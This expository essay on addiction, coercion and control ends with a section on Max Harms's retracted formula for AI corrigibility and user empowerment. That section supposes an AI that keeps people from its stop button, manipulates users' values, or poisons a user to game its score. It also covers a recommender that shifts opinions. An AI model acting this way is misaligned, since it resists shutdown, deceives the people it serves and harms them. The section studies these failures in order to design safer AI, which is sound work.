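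When Zeng and colleagues retested 128 of the participants six months later, most fell into the same group as before. Many of those who had needed information the first time needed it again when the game restarted with the planets and ships reassigned. A clinician who sees someone over several months could easily take a stable tendency to make a certain mistake for a loss of control.

### When punishment is rare

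People were more likely to persist when attacks were rare. In one of the 2023 experiments, some players faced a 10% chance that a click on the dangerous planet would lead to an attack, which took 40% of their points. Others faced a 40% chance of an attack that took 10%. The average loss per click was about the same, since

0.10 × 40% = 0.40 × 10% = 4%.

But the players who suffered frequent small losses avoided the planet more. They were more likely to learn from experience and less likely to ignore the information. Zeng and colleagues found the same.

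One possible reason is that people who are rarely attacked form a wrong theory of the game and then trust it over what the experimenters tell them. If so, telling them before they start should help. *Early contingency information enhances human punishment sensitivity when punishment is frequent* tested this with 195 people. Early information helped people avoid frequent punishment but was relatively ineffective when punishment was rare, so trusting an earlier theory can't be the whole explanation.

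Harm from drugs often resembles the rare attacks, because any one drink or cigarette is unlikely to do noticeable damage, and the damage may come years later. Someone could know that smoking causes heart disease without that knowledge having much influence on whether they smoke the next cigarette. The experiments don't show that addiction works this way, because the participants were students and members of the public playing for points. Zeng and colleagues also found that scores on a questionnaire about problem drinking did not help predict which group people would be in six months later. A direct test would give dependent drug users specific information about the consequences of their own use, then check whether they believed it and whether they used less.

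### Which incentive, and how much of it

The effect of punishment also depends on the reward and on which action is punished. *Differential vulnerability to the punishment of cocaine related behaviours* compared rats that worked for cocaine with rats that worked for sugar. All the rats worked less when the experimenters introduced shocks, but those working for sugar cut back much more. When cocaine was the only reward, occasional shocks for seeking it reduced the rats' efforts more than occasional shocks for taking it. The same cocaine-trained rat could therefore seem more or less compulsive depending on whether the experimenters punished it for pressing the seeking lever or the taking lever.

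The strength of the punishment matters as well. *Role of serotonin neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus in heroin self-administration* notes that earlier researchers could stop rats from taking opioids by making the shocks strong enough. With milder shocks, some rats stopped taking heroin and others continued, although the two groups seemed equally sensitive to heroin and to pain. The rats that continued were resistant to a mild shock, but the earlier experiments suggest that many of them would have stopped if the shock had been stronger.

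Goal sensitivity is therefore a matter of degree and can differ from one incentive to another. A drug user might ignore a small fine but respond to a large one, or ignore any realistic fine but give up a dose for a voucher. He might also keep using despite a one-in-ten chance of a heart attack in the next decade, but stop at once for a urine test he is certain to face on Monday.

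## The willing addict and the person held at gunpoint

Some drug users don't want to stop. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined an addict who is delighted with his addiction but would keep taking the drug even if he came to want not to act on his craving. This addict is a hard case for any test of control, because what he does always matches what he wants.

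Frankfurt starts by noting that people have desires about their own desires. Wanting to take heroin is a first-order desire. A second-order volition is a desire for a particular first-order desire to move one to act. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for heroin, so as to understand his patients, without wanting to act on it. His desire to feel the craving is therefore not a second-order volition.

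Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants to take the drug and also wants not to take it. He has a second-order volition to act on his desire to abstain, but he always acts on the craving instead. In *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) compare someone who gives in because he knows resistance is futile with a sailor who knows his rudder is broken. Frankfurt's wanton addict has the same cravings as the unwilling addict but doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. The willing addict wants to act on his craving, and he does.

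An outcome devaluation test would probably not reveal a problem with the willing addict, because if the drug made him ill and he lost his craving, he would have no urge left to act on. Revealing the problem requires changing what he wants to want while leaving the craving intact. If he became a father and wanted not to act on his craving, he would still take the drug. He resembles a person who takes coffee every morning and happens to want coffee. This is why Scanlon describes the match between the willing addict's craving and his wishes as a coincidence.

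An addict's wishes about his craving could affect whether he is still addicted in five years, even though they don't affect whether he takes the drug tonight. Frankfurt adds that if the craving began to fade, the willing addict would do whatever he could to revive it. The unwilling addict would presumably be glad to let it go.

A second-order volition also differs from an endorsed goal in that it doesn't have to survive informed reflection. Frankfurt allows that people can form one on a whim, without thinking about what is at stake. The willing addict might be delighted only because he hasn't read about the drug's effect on his heart. Gary Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, put more weight on what a person values. In his example, a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, but sees nothing good in doing it.

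Frankfurt thinks the willing addict may be morally responsible for taking the drug, although his will isn't free. Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, defends Frankfurt's treatment of the willing and unwilling addicts on the grounds that both lack control, but only the willing addict expresses himself in what he does. McConnell, in *Is Addiction an Expression of One's Deep Self?*, objects that Sripada's theory would hold people responsible for relapsing while they are struggling to recover. Even if Sripada is right about responsibility, the willing addict's enthusiasm doesn't give him control over the drug.

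### How many reasons a person must respond to

Fischer and Ravizza define control by how a person would respond to reasons for doing something else. The person has to recognise such reasons (receptivity) and act on them (reactivity). Burdman (2021) applies the distinction to drug users in *A Pluralistic Account of Degrees of Control in Addiction*. A smoker who knows he should quit but doesn't has a problem with reactivity. A drinker who denies that alcohol is harming her has a problem with receptivity, as did the players in the planet game who never worked out which planet attracted the pirates.

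Fischer and Ravizza's theory has three grades of responsiveness to reasons. A strongly responsive person would act differently in the most similar situation that gave her sufficient reason to. A weakly responsive person would act differently in some such situation, however far-fetched. For moral responsibility, they require moderate responsiveness, which means that the person recognises reasons in a regular, intelligible pattern and would act on at least one of them. They require only one because they think reactivity, the capacity to act on reasons, is "all of a piece", so that someone who can react to one reason can react to others.

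The philosopher Alfred Mele challenged this with the case of Fred, who is so afraid of leaving his house that he hasn't gone out for ten years and has just missed his daughter's wedding. But he is even more afraid of fire, and if the house had caught fire that day, he would have run out and gone to the wedding. Fischer and Ravizza reply that Fred's urge to stay in is strong but not irresistible, which makes him different from someone whose brain a manipulator is stimulating. So they consider him responsible for staying home but wouldn't blame him for it.

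The fire shows that something can get Fred out of the house, but not that the wedding had any influence on him. He may have weighed the wedding against his fear and found the fear greater, or the wedding may have made no difference. One could tell these apart by combining the two reasons. If the wedding counts for something, a smaller fire should be enough to get him out on the wedding day than on an ordinary Saturday.

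Burdman treats control as a matter of degree, so he doesn't have to draw a line. He imagines Mark, an occasional drinker, and John, a severe alcoholic, who both get drunk on the same night. Either would stop if he believed one more bottle would kill him on the spot, but Mark would also stop for many lesser reasons that wouldn't stop John. His view also explains why a settled routine or a strong ambition needn't involve any loss of control. Burdman's medical student, who studies for long hours and is hard to distract, would still close her books for a wide range of good reasons.

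Burdman mentions two ways to make the idea precise. One measures the proportion of relevant situations in which a person would respond to a good reason, and the other measures how different things would have to be before the person responded. The results can conflict. For example, a man who puts down his glass whenever his sister walks in, but for no other reason, does badly on the first measure but well on the second if she lives next door, because little would have to change for her to walk in.

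How responsive to reasons a person must be to count as in control therefore depends partly on what we want to know. A clinician needs to know whether John would stop drinking for reasons he is likely to encounter, such as a warning from his employer or a bad liver test result. Knowing that he would stop to prevent a nuclear explosion is little help.

### Compulsion and choice

Pickard's *Addiction* describes "The Addict" as a stock character in debates about free will, someone who does what he wants but supposedly suffers from an inner compulsion that the rest of us lack. According to Burdman, Pickard herself thinks people use drugs for a purpose and can choose differently if the purpose becomes less pressing or they find another way to achieve it. She also accepts that addiction can impair control to some extent.

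In surveys of the general population, most people who have been addicted quit by their mid-thirties, often with little help. This is Heyman's (2017) main evidence against the view that addiction is compulsive. People who hold that view often point to relapse. They reason that nobody willingly chooses what is bad for them, so people who return to a ruinous drug must be unable to help it. Heyman traces this reasoning back more than four hundred years, to British clergymen who called drunkenness a disease. Some of the people who quit may even pass Frankfurt's test of free will, since someone who no longer wants his craving to move him, and who then quits, has the will he wanted.

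Burdman describes further signs of flexibility. Heavy smokers sit through long flights without smoking, and some drug users deliberately go through withdrawal so that a smaller, cheaper dose will affect them again. But he thinks those who see addiction as compulsion could reply to the surveys that a craving may be irresistible for years and then become resistible during recovery.

Holton and Berridge think that relapse is a problem for pure choice theories too (*Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice*, 2013). Someone who has gone through withdrawal knows better than anyone what addiction is like, and no longer needs the drug to avoid withdrawal. If addiction were an ordinary choice, this person should be among the least likely to take the drug again. But former users are much more likely to take it than people who never started, and a cue from their old life often triggers the relapse.

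They don't think habit explains this either. A habit is most likely to take over when a person's attention is elsewhere, but thinking attentively about the drug is especially dangerous for an addict. They argue that addictive drugs boost the brain's dopamine signals and so create intense wants that can outlast any pleasure. In one experiment, rats received amphetamine injections and then spent ten days without the drug. When they heard a sound associated with sugar, they pressed a lever for sugar twice as often as rats that had never had the injections.

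Holton and Berridge place a craving somewhere between a desire and an intention. An ordinary wish to visit St Petersburg is one consideration among others, and it weakens if the person hears that Moscow is nicer. A craving doesn't weaken much when the person comes to believe that the drug is worthless, and it leads to action unless self-control stops it. But self-control responds to incentives. Airline pilots and anaesthetists whose employers have caught them using drugs are remarkably good at abstaining when they face frequent random tests and would lose their jobs for failing one. It is easier to put off acting on a vague worry about health.

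On this account, the result of a test should depend on which goal the experimenter changes. Convincing a pilot that cocaine is no longer enjoyable might leave his craving as strong as before, while putting his licence at risk would get him to resist it. Patients who abstain for vouchers in contingency management fit the same pattern. However, Holton and Berridge admit that they have no real theory of when self-control succeeds. Without one, their account can explain, after the fact, almost any mixture of abstinence and relapse.

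One can also call drug use compulsive without claiming that the urge is irresistible. In a common treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, a patient who fears contamination from dogs pats a dog and then waits longer and longer before washing. The treatment depends on the patient being able to wait. Clinicians still call the washing compulsive, because certain situations keep triggering it and the patient finds it very hard to resist, often while thinking it pointless. If drug use is compulsive in this sense, then addicts choose to take drugs, but abstaining takes much more effort for them than for other people. This view is more plausible than the idea that they have no control, and it fits both the surveys and the relapses.

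### Handing over a wallet

A robber points a gun at a woman and demands her wallet, and she gives it to him. She isn't addicted and is thinking clearly, but the robber's aims determine what she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that earlier thinkers commonly understood coercion as the use of power to gain advantages over others, punish disobedience or impose one's will.

The modern debate began with Robert Nozick's 1969 essay on coercion. E-International Relations' *Can Offers Ever Restrict Freedom?* explains that, on Nozick's account, the robber coerces the woman only if she gives in. If she runs away with her wallet, he has threatened her but not coerced her. Unlike an offer, a threat would make her worse off than a baseline, which for Nozick is roughly the normal and expected course of events.

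Frankfurt objected that this baseline is unstable. *Coercion* (2026), a course handout on his views, gives the example of a merchant who raises his prices, which leaves his customers worse off than they expected to be but only makes them a poorer offer. Frankfurt proposed a baseline that leaves out whatever the person making the proposal contributes. The customers wouldn't have the merchant's goods at any price without him, while the woman would walk home with both her wallet and her life if the robber weren't there.

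Alan Wertheimer used a moral baseline instead, which depends on how the other person is entitled to be treated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he thought several baselines are useful and the right one depends on what is at issue. For example, a judge might reject a confession because of pressure that wouldn't excuse a killing.

The robber is making a threat on any of these baselines, but the woman's choice would pass a simple test of goal sensitivity. She knows what handing over the wallet is likely to achieve, and she wants that result. She would keep her money if she discovered that the gun was a toy, and she might keep it if she didn't care whether she lived.

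Her other goals no longer affect her choices. Suppose the wallet contains £100. We can compare what she would do with the money if her goals were different.

| What she wants | What she does with the £100 if nobody threatens her | What she does when the robber demands it |
|---|---|---|
| To live and to pay her rent | Pays her landlord | Hands it over |
| To live and to help a charity | Gives it to the charity | Hands it over |
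| To live and to hear a concert | Buys a ticket | Hands it over |
| To pay her rent, whether or not she lives | Pays her landlord | May refuse |

Someone who saw what she did with the money on an ordinary day could work out which of these goals she had. At gunpoint, her choice shows only that she wants to live, as nearly everyone does. Her choice is highly sensitive to that goal and insensitive to the rest, so an experimenter who varied only her wish to live would conclude that she was in full control.

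### Cliffs, storms and loyal friends

People with different values can all do the same thing without being coerced. Hikers who disagree about politics, religion and money all stop at the edge of a cliff. Aristotle gave the example of sailors who throw their cargo overboard in a storm. Any sensible captain would do this, whatever he planned to do with the profit.

*Coercion* (Cohen-Almagor, 2021) distinguishes coercion by circumstances from coercion by a person. The sailors fit the first kind. The storm restricts their choices as severely as a robber would, but it has no aims, so nobody's will has replaced theirs.

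A person of firm principle can also make the same choice under very different conditions. Suppose a woman refuses to betray a friend for £100 or £10,000, whether she is rich or poor, and even if she loses a promotion by refusing. She is still responding to her goals, because her refusal depends on her loyalty, which outweighs her interest in money and her career. Her choice would look rigid to an observer who varied only those two interests, but she might well go to the police if she learned that the friend had killed someone.

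### Two questions about the threat

If a person makes the same choice whatever their other goals are, that is therefore a reason to look for outside control, but it doesn't prove that there is any. The logic of the devaluation test suggests two further questions, although neither comes from Nozick, Frankfurt or Wertheimer. Does the choice vary with the person's values again once the threat is removed? And does the choice change when the threatener's demand changes?

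For the woman held at gunpoint, the answer to both questions is yes. If the police disarm the robber, her money goes to the landlord, the charity or the concert hall, as she had planned. If the robber asks for her phone instead of her wallet, she hands over her phone, whatever she had planned to do with the money.

The hikers satisfy only the first condition. If someone built a bridge from the edge of the cliff, the hikers would go their separate ways. But the cliff makes no demand that could change, and it does nothing to stop them from using the bridge, whereas a robber who saw his victim edging towards a side street would block it.

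The loyal friend meets neither condition. She isn't responding to a threat that anyone could remove, and she stays silent when the police demand that she talk. If she were silent out of fear of her friend, she might talk once the friend was in prison.

Addiction doesn't satisfy the second condition either, unless another person uses it. Fischer and Ravizza note that someone with irresistible urges lacks control but need not be under anyone else's control, whereas a person whose brain someone else is manipulating is like a marionette. A dealer can bring an addict closer to being under someone else's control. If he withholds a dose until the addict delivers a package, and the addict will take it to any address he names, the dealer's aims determine where the addict goes.

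*Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* points out that most philosophical work since Nozick has explained coercion by how the victim's situation changes. Asking what happens when the demand changes brings the coercer back into the explanation. Observing the victim alone isn't enough to answer that question, because an observer would also need to know what the coercer wanted and see what happened when he wanted something else.

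The two questions can produce false alarms. A waiter brings whatever dish a customer orders, and would do something else with his evening if nobody paid him. Changing the customer's order changes what he does, just as changing the robber's demand changes what the woman does. But wages are an offer, because the waiter can turn down the job and be no worse off than if the restaurant had never existed. The baseline that Nozick and his critics argued about is therefore still needed to tell offers from threats.

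Even a real threat may be legitimate. *On the moral objection to coercion* (2015) gives the example of a coach who threatens to make her players run laps if they are late for practice. If she moves practice to seven o'clock, they come at seven, and without the threat some would stay in bed. The two questions correctly detect her influence over when they arrive, but they can't show whether she is wronging anyone.

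Tests of choices can also miss control altogether. A man locked in a cellar can't choose to leave, so there is no choice to test. *Coercion as enforcement* argues that the power to stop people by force, or by threats backed by force, is more fundamental to coercion than pressure on a person's will. That view fits the locked cellar better than any test of choices does.

Someone who changes a person's goals may not need to threaten them. In a footnote, Frankfurt imagines that another person deliberately made the willing addict an addict, and concludes that both the addict and that other person may be fully responsible for the addict's drug use. Michael Bratman, in an exchange with Fischer and Ravizza, imagines a neurosurgeon who secretly gives a man new desires that fit together and keep responding to reasons. Bratman thinks the man may still be a responsible person, even if the surgeon did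 wrong. Fischer and Ravizza think it matters how the man came to have those desires.

Garnett (2015) argues in *Freedom and Indoctrination* that ordinary indoctrination deprives people of a kind of freedom he calls social autonomy, and that the same idea explains what goes wrong in stranger cases of manipulation. People manipulated in these ways might act the same even if the manipulator left, so detecting the manipulation would require knowing what they wanted before and who changed it.

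### Coercive control in intimate relationships

A threat at home can last much longer than a robbery, sometimes for years. The sociologist Evan Stark used the term "coercive control" for a pattern in which one partner dominates the other through intimidation, isolation and regulation of daily life, often but not always accompanied by violence. He was writing mainly about men who control women. He argued that courts miss much of the harm when they look only at separate assaults, because the pattern takes away the victim's liberty even on days without violence.

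Section 76 of the Serious Crime Act 2015 made controlling or coercive behaviour in an intimate or family relationship a crime in England and Wales, with a maximum sentence of five years. The behaviour is an offence only if it is repeated or continuous, it has a serious effect on the victim, and the offender knows or ought to know that it will. The effect is serious if the behaviour makes the victim fear violence on at least two occasions, or causes alarm or distress that substantially disrupts the victim's usual daily activities.

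The statute doesn't require the victim to comply. A woman who sees her sister every week in defiance of her husband, and is terrified each time she comes home, could still be a victim under it. On Nozick's account, her husband has failed to coerce her into staying away, and a test based only on her visits would show that her choices still followed her own wishes, even though making them exposes her to fear that nobody should have to endure.

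Compliance is harder to interpret because couples adapt to each other all the time. Suppose a woman serves dinner at six because her husband wants it then, and moves it to seven when his shifts change and he wants it later. A woman who simply loves her husband might do the same, so the change shows little by itself. Her behavior when she can ignore him without penalty would reveal more. The loving wife may still cook at seven, but on some evenings she will work late or go out, and she won't be afraid to tell him.

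An abuser may also have no need to state his demands. After a few frightening evenings, his wife may choose her clothes and friends by guessing what would anger him. An outsider would hear no threat, and she would seem to be doing as she pleased. The second question then has to be about what she believes he wants. If she stops wearing red when she comes to think he dislikes it, and starts again when she learns she was wrong, her choice is following his wishes as she understands them.

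Removing the threat is difficult as well. A husband who goes away for a weekend can still phone her, check the bank account and come home on Sunday, so his wife may keep to his rules while he is gone. An observer who saw no change might conclude that the rules were her own preference. Moving out doesn't always end the threat either, and since 2023 the offence in England and Wales has also covered former partners who no longer live together.

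Some people keep following a coercer's rules long after the danger has passed. Two years after her husband's death, a woman might still serve dinner at six out of habit, or because she has come to like eating early. She might also believe that a decent wife serves dinner at six, because he told her so for twenty years. She should find a habit fairly easy to change once she notices it and wants to eat later, but if he changed her beliefs, she may see no reason to try.

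## A formal measure of whether choices express a person's values

A woman robbed at gunpoint hands over her £100 whether she had planned to spend it on rent, a charity donation or a concert ticket. In 2024 Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a formula that compares what a person would do under different goals like these and produces a number, which he called power. He withdrew the formula a year later because an AI system that maximised this number could do terrible harm.

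Harms wanted to specify an AI that leaves its user in charge. Suppose an AI earns points for making paperclips and for shutting down when a stop button is pressed. If paperclips earn more, the AI has a reason to keep people away from the button. If shutting down earns more, it has a reason to press the button itself or frighten someone into pressing it. Either way, the AI shuts down when the button is pressed, but it tries to control whether that happens. Harms thought an AI should instead aim to give its user power and avoid manipulating her, so he needed to define power and manipulation.

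### From values to outcomes

His diagram has four parts, joined by arrows from cause to effect. The environment includes everything that shapes a person's values, such as genes, brainwashing and whatever an AI does. Values are what the person wants, and actions are what she deliberately does. The domain is the part of the world in question, such as her diet. The environment affects the other three, values affect actions, and actions affect the domain. Values also affect the domain directly, because other people may guess what she wants from her body language and respond to that instead of to her actions.

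Power, for Harms, is influence along the path from values through actions to the domain. For a person with values v in environment x,

localPower(x, v) = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)].

Here the function v gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person likes more, and E stands for an average. The formula also uses a second set of values, v′, drawn at random from a fixed distribution Q. In the first term, the person acts on v, taking action a with probability P(A | x, v), and outcome d follows with probability P(D | x, v′, a). In the second term, she acts on v′, taking action a′ with probability P(A | x, v′), and outcome d′ follows with probability P(D | x, v′, a′).

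Both terms use v to rate the outcome, and in both the rest of the world responds as if her values were v′. They differ only in which values she acts on. Local power is therefore how much better the outcome is, by her own standards, when she acts on her own values than when she acts on a random set of values.

### Queen Alice's dinner

In Harms's example, a queen called Alice rates pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50, on a scale from −100 to 100. She orders her favourite dish 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other two dishes 15% of the time.

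Alice gets pizza with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.645, and each of the other dishes with probability 0.1775. The first term is

0.645 × 80 + 0.1775 × 10 − 0.1775 × 50 = 44.5.

In the second term she orders according to random tastes, so each dish is equally likely to arrive and the term is the average of her three ratings, 13.3. Her power is 44.5 − 13.3, or about 31. If the servants always bring what she orders, the first term rises to 70 and her power to 56.7.

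Now suppose the servants ignore Alice's orders, read her wishes from her body language and bring her favourite, pizza, every night. Her average is 80, higher than with obedient servants, because her occasional slips no longer matter. But her power is 0, because her orders make no difference and so both terms come to 13.3.

Alice is powerless even though she gets exactly what she wants, because her choices no longer affect her dinner. If the servants misread her one evening, she couldn't correct them by ordering something else. Her orders still depend on her tastes, so her goal sensitivity is as high as before.

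A reader asked Harms whether an AI could cheat by making its user ask for whatever was easiest to provide. He replied with the case of an AI that forces everyone to order pizza, regardless of what they like. Alice's power is again 0, because someone with random tastes would place the same order. Here the servants may obey her perfectly, but her actions don't depend on her values. She is like the fixed chooser who takes coffee every morning and happens to want it.

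Power also separates the fixed chooser from the misinformed one, who trusts the swapped labels and always gets the wrong drink. Suppose the right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and a person is equally likely to want tea or coffee. The noisy chooser, who is right 80% of the time, then has a power of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The fixed chooser has 0, and the misinformed chooser has 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. A negative score means that a person's choices depend on her goals but work against them. This suggests a mistake, though another person may have caused it, for example by swapping the labels to sell more coffee.

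Harms drew v′ from a distribution Q that he fixed in advance, giving simpler sets of values more weight, rather than from the values Alice is actually likely to have. If he had used her likely values and she were certain to love pizza, v′ would always equal v, the two terms would be identical, and her power would be 0 even with obedient servants. An AI could then increase her power by making her tastes more random. In Alice's case, Q makes every whole-number rating from −100 to 100 equally likely for each dish. Averaged over these possible tastes, her power is about 43 with obedient servants and 23 with unreliable ones.

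### When the values themselves change

Because Q is fixed, the formula can't detect a change in what Alice wants. If a servant slipped her a pill that made her love broccoli and then served the broccoli she ordered, her power could be as high as before. The drugged businessman also acted on his desires, although a tourist's pill had produced them.

Harms defined an AI's empowerment of its user as the average power she has when the AI follows a given policy, π, minus the power she would have if it did nothing, π₀. An AI that maximised empowerment alone would have no reason to leave her values as they were, and would rewrite them whenever that gave her more power. He therefore added a term for changes to the values:

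manipulation(π) = (1 + max(0, −empowerment(π))) / sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀)) − 1.

P(V | π) is the probability of each set of values given what the AI does, and P(V | π₀) is that probability if the AI does nothing. The function sim measures how similar the two are, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The numerator exceeds 1 only if the AI has reduced the user's power.

Suppose Alice would be equally likely to prefer pizza or broccoli without the AI, but is 90% likely to prefer broccoli after talking to it. One measure Harms suggests gives a similarity of 0.69 between these preferences. If her power hasn't fallen, manipulation is 1/0.69 − 1, or about 0.4. If the AI has also reduced her power by 10 points, manipulation is about 15. Harms multiplies empowerment by similarity to get the AI's overall score, so a high score requires both.

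He called this measure of value change crude. If Alice asks for lessons in the history of philosophy and they change what she cares about, the formula penalises the AI just as it would for brainwashing her into the same views.

Values also change without anyone's help, so Harms calculated power separately for each moment. With a simple average over all moments, an AI once ordered to make paperclips might keep making them forever, however often its user said she had changed her mind. He preferred to give most weight to the present. But if a gambler resolves every Monday to stop and gives in every Saturday, the AI would then help him stop on Monday and help him gamble on Saturday. Calculating power at a given moment doesn't determine which of these goals the AI ought to serve.

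### The retraction

Harms warned from the start that his formula was probably wrong. He had noticed that an AI might raise its score by making some outcomes worse, but he wasn't sure how much this mattered. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) then proposed training AI models whose overriding goal is to empower their users, and suggested a formal measure of corrigibility as one source of reward. Later that year, while working through a toy problem, Harms found that an AI could indeed raise its score by making some outcomes worse.

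Because the measure subtracts the second term from the first, an AI can raise its score by lowering the second term. In the first term, the person acts on values v while the AI sees values v′, so her actions usually don't match the values it sees. In the second, she has values v′ and acts on them, so the two match. A powerful AI that can read both her values and her actions can tell these cases apart, and it gets the highest score by obeying her when they don't match and making the outcome as bad as possible when they do. Real people's actions usually match their values, so in practice the AI would produce the bad outcome.

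Alice's household can show this with numbers. Suppose the servants can also serve poison, which everybody rates at −100. They read Alice's tastes and listen to her order. If she orders the dish they know she likes best, they bring poison, and otherwise they bring what she ordered. In the first term, the tastes they read are random, so her order matches them a third of the time, and the average is

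1/3 × (−100) + 2/3 × 70 ≈ 13.3.

In the second term, the order matches 90% of the time, and the average is

0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 13.3 ≈ −88.7.

The difference is 102, far more than obedient servants can achieve. But the real Alice orders pizza nine nights in ten, and gets poison whenever she does.

| Household | Average rating of what Alice gets | Her power | Do her orders depend on her tastes? |
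|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable servants | 44.5 | 31.2 | Yes |
| Obedient servants | 70 | 56.7 | Yes |
| Servants who read her wishes and ignore her orders | 80 | 0 | Yes |
| Obedient servants, but an AI makes everyone order pizza | 80 | 0 | No |
| Servants who poison her when she orders her favourite | −92 | 102 | Yes |

The simplest repair is to drop the second term, but Alice would then score 80 in the household where everyone has to order pizza and only 70 with obedient servants, because she happens to like pizza. Averaging over all possible tastes removes the effect of her particular taste. Harms saw a further problem. An AI with an ambiguous instruction would do best by serving the most typical values, and might gather power for itself until the user clarified what she wanted. He also considered replacing v′ in part of the second term with a third set of values, so that matches would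 be equally rare in both terms. This would make the poisoners score lower than the obedient servants, but he thought it complicated the formula without capturing what power is. He ultimately recommended keeping the whole formalism only as a cautionary tale.

### Measuring power without maximising it

The flaw is fatal for an AI that tries to maximise power. For someone who only measures power, it may or may not matter, depending on whether the score is zero or high.

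If people's actions don't depend on their values, the two terms are the same and power is 0, however good or bad the environment is for them. Harms's retraction doesn't affect this result. It applies to Alice when she has to order pizza, and to an overtrained rat that presses for pellets whether or not it wants them. Alice also scores 0 when her servants ignore her orders, so an observer can't tell from a score of 0 which link is missing and has to check separately whether her orders change with her tastes.

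High scores are less trustworthy. The poisoned queen's score of 102 is wrong even if nobody set out to maximise it. A household would be unlikely to work like that by accident, since the servants would have to punish her whenever she acted on her own wishes. But a jealous husband might do something similar by letting his wife go anywhere except where he can tell she really wants to go. If she hates staying at home, his rule could raise her score.

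A researcher can guard against this by also recording what people get when they act on their own values. The researcher would then see Alice's average of −92 and detect the poisoners. This works as long as no powerful system is optimizing the score. If a company trained an AI to do well on the measure, the AI might find another way to raise the score that the extra check doesn't cover.

Calculating power is also much harder for a real person than for Alice, because nobody can give someone random values and watch what happens. In Harms's terms, an outcome devaluation test only estimates P(A | x, v) for two versions of v, such as wanting a pellet and not wanting it. The test doesn't involve reversing the sign of anyone's welfare, so the flaw doesn't affect it, but it also leaves out how the rest of the world responds.

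### Scoring goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues' measure, which was used to score the cheese-seeking mouse, compares a person's behaviour with that of imaginary choosers who pursue a given goal with varying competence. Each chooser picks an option with a probability proportional to exp(β × the option's expected value). When β is 0, the chooser picks at random, and when β is very large, it almost always picks the best option. The score is how much better the best-fitting chooser predicts the person's behaviour than random guessing does.

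This measure can be badly wrong if the observer sees only people with the same tastes. If Alice has to order pizza every night, she looks like someone perfectly devoted to getting pizza. With three dishes, she gets the maximum score, ln 3 (about 1.10), even though her power is 0.

The solution is to vary her tastes and score her orders against the goal of getting whatever she likes best. Suppose each dish is equally likely to be her favourite. If she is free to choose and orders her favourite 90% of the time, she scores 0.70. If she has to order pizza, she scores 0. Unreliable servants don't lower her score, because the measure reflects how well she chooses, not how well they carry out her orders. But if they ignore her orders completely, she scores 0, because nothing can be goal-directed towards an outcome it can't affect, as MacDermott and colleagues prove.

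Doing well at an easy goal is weaker evidence of pursuing it, so the score is lower. MacDermott and colleagues simulated an agent that had to reach a goal square while avoiding a cliff, then added more goal squares. The best possible policy scored 37.8 with one goal square and between 16.8 and 21.4 with two to four, because many other policies also did well when there were more goal squares. Similarly, if Alice liked nearly every dish, enjoying her dinner would be little evidence that she had chosen it.

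A low score can come from lack of ability. If Alice had to order in a language she barely spoke, her orders might look random however much she wanted pizza. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises the same concern about AI systems, which may fail at a task because they lack the ability rather than the goal. The researchers therefore tested a language model's abilities first, then changed the layout of the grid it had to cross without making the task harder. They also examined its internal states.

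The score also depends on what the observer decides to measure. MacDermott and colleagues note that any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score if taking those actions can count as its goal. This supports Rajcic and Søgaard's view that such scores describe how well a formal model fits a system.

### Looking for the controller

None of these scores measures whether another agent has arranged things to get what it wants. Kenton and colleagues' test is better suited to detecting this, because one can apply it to the suspected controller instead of the person.

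They illustrate it with a mouse on ice. The mouse slips and goes the wrong way 25% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Heading right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the ice became so slippery that the mouse went the wrong way 75% of the time, heading left would get the cheese with the same probability. A mouse that learned about the change and switched to heading left would count as an agent.

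A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A thermostat alone isn't an agent either, because it would work the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most AI systems trained by reinforcement learning. The finished system usually has a fixed policy that won't adapt when the effects of its actions change, but training would have produced a different policy if those effects had been different. An investigator who tested only the finished system could therefore miss the goal-directed influence of its training.

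The test can also separate what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. If whether the mouse got the cheese no longer depended on where it ended up, the mouse would stop caring how slippery the ice was, so its position was only a means to the cheese. However, the answer depends on what the investigator includes in the model. If they left out the cheese, the mouse's position would appear to be its goal.

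Kenton and colleagues apply the test to systems that recommend content online. Such a system might push people towards extreme views because people with extreme views click more predictably. Earlier work had proposed a safeguard: reward the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts from the user's original opinions, not for actual clicks. The system would then seem to have no incentive to change anyone's opinions.

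Kenton and colleagues found that this depends on where the model of the user comes from. If engineers build it from records of past clicks, those records reflect how people's opinions shifted after they saw the recommendations. If opinions had shifted differently, the records would be different, and so would the model and the recommendations. The system would then be adapting to how it influences people, which Kenton and colleagues treat as a sign of goal-directed influence. To check for this, an investigator would have to change how people respond to recommendations, most easily with simulated users, and then retrain the system.

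## Social media and chatbot users who say they want to stop

Many people say they spend more time on social media than they would like, and social media and phones rank high among the things people feel unable to control. As with the weekend gambler, a gap between what they say they want and what they do doesn't by itself show that they have lost control. To find out, a researcher would have to change what they want, or the consequences of their use, and then record what they do. Few studies of digital products have done this.

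### Paying people to use social media less

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. The economists temporarily paid some people to use social media less, and let some people set limits on their own future screen time. The payments reduced use both while they lasted and afterwards. Letting people set limits also reduced use substantially.

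Social media users respond to payment much like patients who abstain from cocaine in exchange for vouchers. This shows that money can change what people do, but it does not show whether the users would stop if they no longer enjoyed social media.

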